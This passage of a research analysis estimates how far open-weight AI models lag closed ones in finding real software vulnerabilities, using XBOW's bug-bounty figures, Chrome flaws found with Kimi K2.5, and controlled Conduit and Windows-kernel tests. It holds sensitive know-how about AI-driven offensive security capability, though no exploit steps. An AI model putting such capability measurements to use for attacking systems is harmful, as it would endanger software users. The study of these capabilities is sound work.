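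XBOW is the weakest of these sources because the figures come from the company itself. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* divides its 886 closed reports into 130 that companies had resolved, 303 accepted but not yet resolved, 208 duplicates, 209 marked informative and 36 marked not applicable. The 72% precision counts the duplicates as correct. Without them, only 433 of the 886 were correct, or 49%, just short of "most". Counting duplicates is reasonable when measuring ability, since they describe real flaws, but the start date of the 9.9-month lag depends on that choice. If the finds at both ends of the lag must have checkable details or independent confirmation, XBOW is excluded and the lag is 7.8 months.

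Systems that anyone could sign up for reached capable level 5.0 months after the first system and expert level 8.9 months after it. Open-weight systems trailed these public systems by only 4.9 months at capable level and 4.8 at expert level, which is close to the benchmark lag. The match may be a coincidence, because the 8.9-month figure ranges from 0.2 to 9.7 months depending on which source is dropped.

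Neither open-weight models nor public closed systems had met the standard in the table's last row on real software by 7 November, so that row is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it looks. An open-weight model had also done well on this kind of code. Google accepted all ten flaws found with Kimi K2.5 in Chrome, which experts and fuzzers have examined for years. It received at least four of them in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's finds.

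Ten reports are too few to establish expert precision, however. Even if every report were correct, it would take 29 to rule out a true precision below 90% at the usual 5% level (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). The date may therefore be missing as much because the sample is small as because the model is weak.

### The release gap and the use gap

The lag between two finds can be split into two parts. Let R be a model's release date and T the date of its first documented find:

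T_open − T_closed = (R_open − R_closed) + [(T_open − R_open) − (T_closed − R_closed)]

The lag between finds is the sum of two gaps. The release gap is the time between the releases of the two models. The use gap is how much longer it took to get from release to the first documented find with the open-weight model than with the closed one. If the release gap is about the same as the benchmark lag, the lag between finds will be longer than the benchmark lag whenever the use gap is positive.

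Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model used for the two capable finds, on 27 January 2026. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) appeared 85 days later, on 22 April.

The closed side is less certain because XBOW didn't say which models found the flaws. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* describes a harness that switched at random between two or three models in a single conversation. The models XBOW tried included Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In August, XBOW (2025) called a combination of Sonnet and Gemini its best engine before GPT-5. The table covers the three most likely models and uses the date of XBOW's post, 24 June 2025, as the date of the find.

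| Closed model | Release | Release gap | Closed model's wait | Use gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | 337 days | 120 days | −35 days | 302 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 25 March 2025 | 308 days | 91 days | −6 days | 302 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 250 days | 33 days | +52 days | 302 days |

The gap between release dates accounts for at least 250 of the 302 days (9.9 months), and possibly all of them. The time from release to first documented find was about as long for Kimi K2.5 as for the closed models, so delays in using it can't explain much of the lag.

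The first flaw was reported earlier than the paper suggests. FreeBSD's copy of a Chrome release note dates the report of CVE-2026-5274, one of the ten, to 1 March 2026, 33 days after the release of Kimi K2.5. But XBOW was finding flaws well before it published, too. Companies had rated 885 of its submissions over the 90 days before it published, so it was probably sending reports by late March 2025. Comparing the two report dates would make the lag about 11 months, although neither date shows when the system's precision first passed the threshold.

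At expert level, the release gap is at least eleven months. The DeepSeek V4 Pro version used for that result is labelled 0813, presumably for 13 August, and the study followed about ten weeks later. The use gap is at most those ten weeks, and it would be shorter if the model in the Android agent had also been out for a while.

But this calculation uses the release date of the model somebody used, which may not have been the first one capable of the work. If an open-weight model from October 2025 could have done the Chrome search, about three months of the apparent release gap are due to nobody having tried it. Closed models may also have been capable earlier. XBOW says Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in June 2024, was well ahead of the other models it tested for months. If that model could have done the work, closed models were ready much earlier than the dates in the table. So the survey's 9.9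 months isn't a strict upper bound on the lag between capable models.

### Reasons an open-weight find might come late

The best evidence that open-weight models have been neglected is an agent that searched device firmware in November 2025. Lbath and colleagues rate it A4 among public systems, where other results support it, but only A3 among open-weight systems, where none do. With the same support, open-weight systems would have first reached A4 in November 2025, and the lag would have been about 5 months instead of 9.9. The 4.9-month gap between public and open-weight systems at the capable level therefore depends on a shortage of supporting results. That shortage could exist because fewer skilled teams worked with open-weight models, or because teams tried them and failed.

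A similar delay appears at A3. Open-weight models reached that level on a benchmark in May 2025, but the first result on real software came six months later. That could mean nobody tried sooner, or that the benchmark was easier than real software.

A skilled team that always runs the best frontier model, as Cloudflare does, won't record a vulnerability found by an open-weight model until such a model is the best available, even if open-weight models have been able to find vulnerabilities for a year. This makes the measured lag longer than the true lag in ability, though nobody has counted how many teams work this way.

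Sponsored access to closed models should also lengthen the lag, by making the first closed find earlier. AIxCC's free credits can't have had this effect, because the flaws planted for the competition don't set any of the dates for real software. XBOW says it chose models by their scores on its own tests. Sponsorship probably matters more for heavily audited code, since Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on a very large scale and paid firms to check the results. Z.ai's programme is the only one of comparable size for an open-weight model.

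Embargoes lengthen the lag only if they delay open-weight finds more than closed ones. They apparently didn't for the capable pair, since the Kimi paper came out 52 days after the first known report, while XBOW published about three months after it began sending most of its reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde avoided the delay by hiding the name of the project they searched. Embargoes could affect the audited-code lag more, because in August Z.ai was keeping 98% of its ledger secret, and the ledger includes parts of the Linux kernel. If enough of those finds are confirmed, the open-weight date could move back to late August, when Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights, which would make the lag about three months.

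Missing credits can make the estimate too high or too low. Two other pseudonyms, each a long string of letters and digits, appear on 13 of the 52 fixes in two Chrome release notes that FreeBSD copied. Those 13 flaws were all reported within five weeks of each other, but the notes don't show whether the finders used AI. Even perfect credits wouldn't give a date for capable or expert results, because a catalogue of accepted flaws doesn't show how many reports were wrong.

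Unlike most of these causes, later harnesses make the lag between finds understate the lag between the models themselves, because an open-weight model that follows a closed one usually benefits from a year of better prompts and tools. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that replacing a minimal prompt with a detailed one raised the number of security flaws GLM-5.1 found in Conduit from 30.5 to 71.5 per run, while GPT-5.5 went from 80 to 86.5. GLM-5.1's false reports also rose, from 13% to 28%. Nobody has run Kimi K2.5 in XBOW's 2025 harness, so the effect on the 9.9-month lag is unknown.

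The difference in targets, however, could make the 9.9-month estimate too long. XBOW tested live websites. The companies rated 296 of its 885 submissions as high or critical, so the criticism reported in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, that it mostly found minor flaws, goes too far. Still, a flaw in Chrome is normally much harder to find than one in an ordinary website, so an open-weight agent might have matched XBOW on websites before one succeeded on Chrome.

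### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

The opposite explanation is that the real finds date the lag correctly and the benchmarks understate it. Real code may demand skills that benchmarks barely test, and developers can train for a public benchmark. For example, of the seven models Kim and colleagues ran on the Windows kernel, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest published score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, but it found 19 bugs, compared with 116 for GPT-6 Sol.

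Controlled tests on real code, in which the same researchers run every model, can help to separate the two explanations. The lag should shrink in these tests if it exists mainly because few people use open-weight models, but remain if real code is harder for those models. Three models were run in both the Conduit and Windows tests.

| Model | Weights | Conduit: security flaws per run | Conduit: false reports | Windows kernel: unique bugs |
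|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 121 | 15.0% | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 83 | 13.9% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 76.5 | 15.8% | 56 |

GLM-5.3 found more security flaws in Conduit than any closed model in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 95. But in Windows it found fewer than a quarter as many as Opus 5. So open-weight models don't always do worse than closed ones on real code. Unlike the agents on Conduit, those in the Windows test had no source code or list of suspicious files, and they had to crash the kernel to prove each flaw.

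In a smaller test that falls between the two, Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave models 21 files from C and C++ projects, each with a known flaw. GLM-5.1 found 8 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found 14, so GLM-5.1 found 57% as many. On Conduit, with the same detailed prompt, it had found 83% as many. The larger gap here fits the idea that open-weight models fall further behind on low-level code, but 21 files are too few to establish it.

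Conduit also gives a rough estimate of the lag at expert precision, without a use gap. GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, had a false-report rate of 6.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 26.3% for its April version and 5.5% for its August version. That puts the lag at about four months, much less than the survey's 13.7 months. It could be longer, because an older closed model that the study didn't include might also have passed 90% precision. The August version had caught up with GPT-5.5 in precision but still found fewer flaws, 50 per run against 86.5.

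For capable results, the lag dated from real finds may differ little from the benchmark lag. The 9.9 months falls just inside the survey's interval for the benchmark lag, 5.4 to 10.0 months. It also covers a period when open-weight models were further behind, since AISI's tests put releases from early and mid-2025 at 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.3's four-month lag is for a later generation of models.

The expert figure of 13.7 months is a poor guide to the models' relative ability. It falls to 5.0 months if one early result is dropped, and the Conduit data suggest a lag of about four months on code that isn't especially hard. Late or missing documentation probably explains more of the 13.7 months than benchmarks that overstate open-weight models' ability do.

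The harder-code explanation is stronger for heavily audited, low-level code, because the Windows test shows a large difference between models even when the same people run all of them. More users wouldn't remove that difference. GLM-5.3 found 13 bugs in Windows, which is a reason to doubt that Lambert's comparison of the model with Mythos Preview extends to this kind of search.

The absence of a documented open-weight find at that level is weaker evidence, because GLM-5.3's weights were due for release only about ten weeks before 7 November. DeepSeek V4 Pro's expert result came about ten weeks after its release, and Kimi K2.5's paper took about two weeks longer. If no such find has appeared by spring 2027, lack of use will be a much less convincing explanation.
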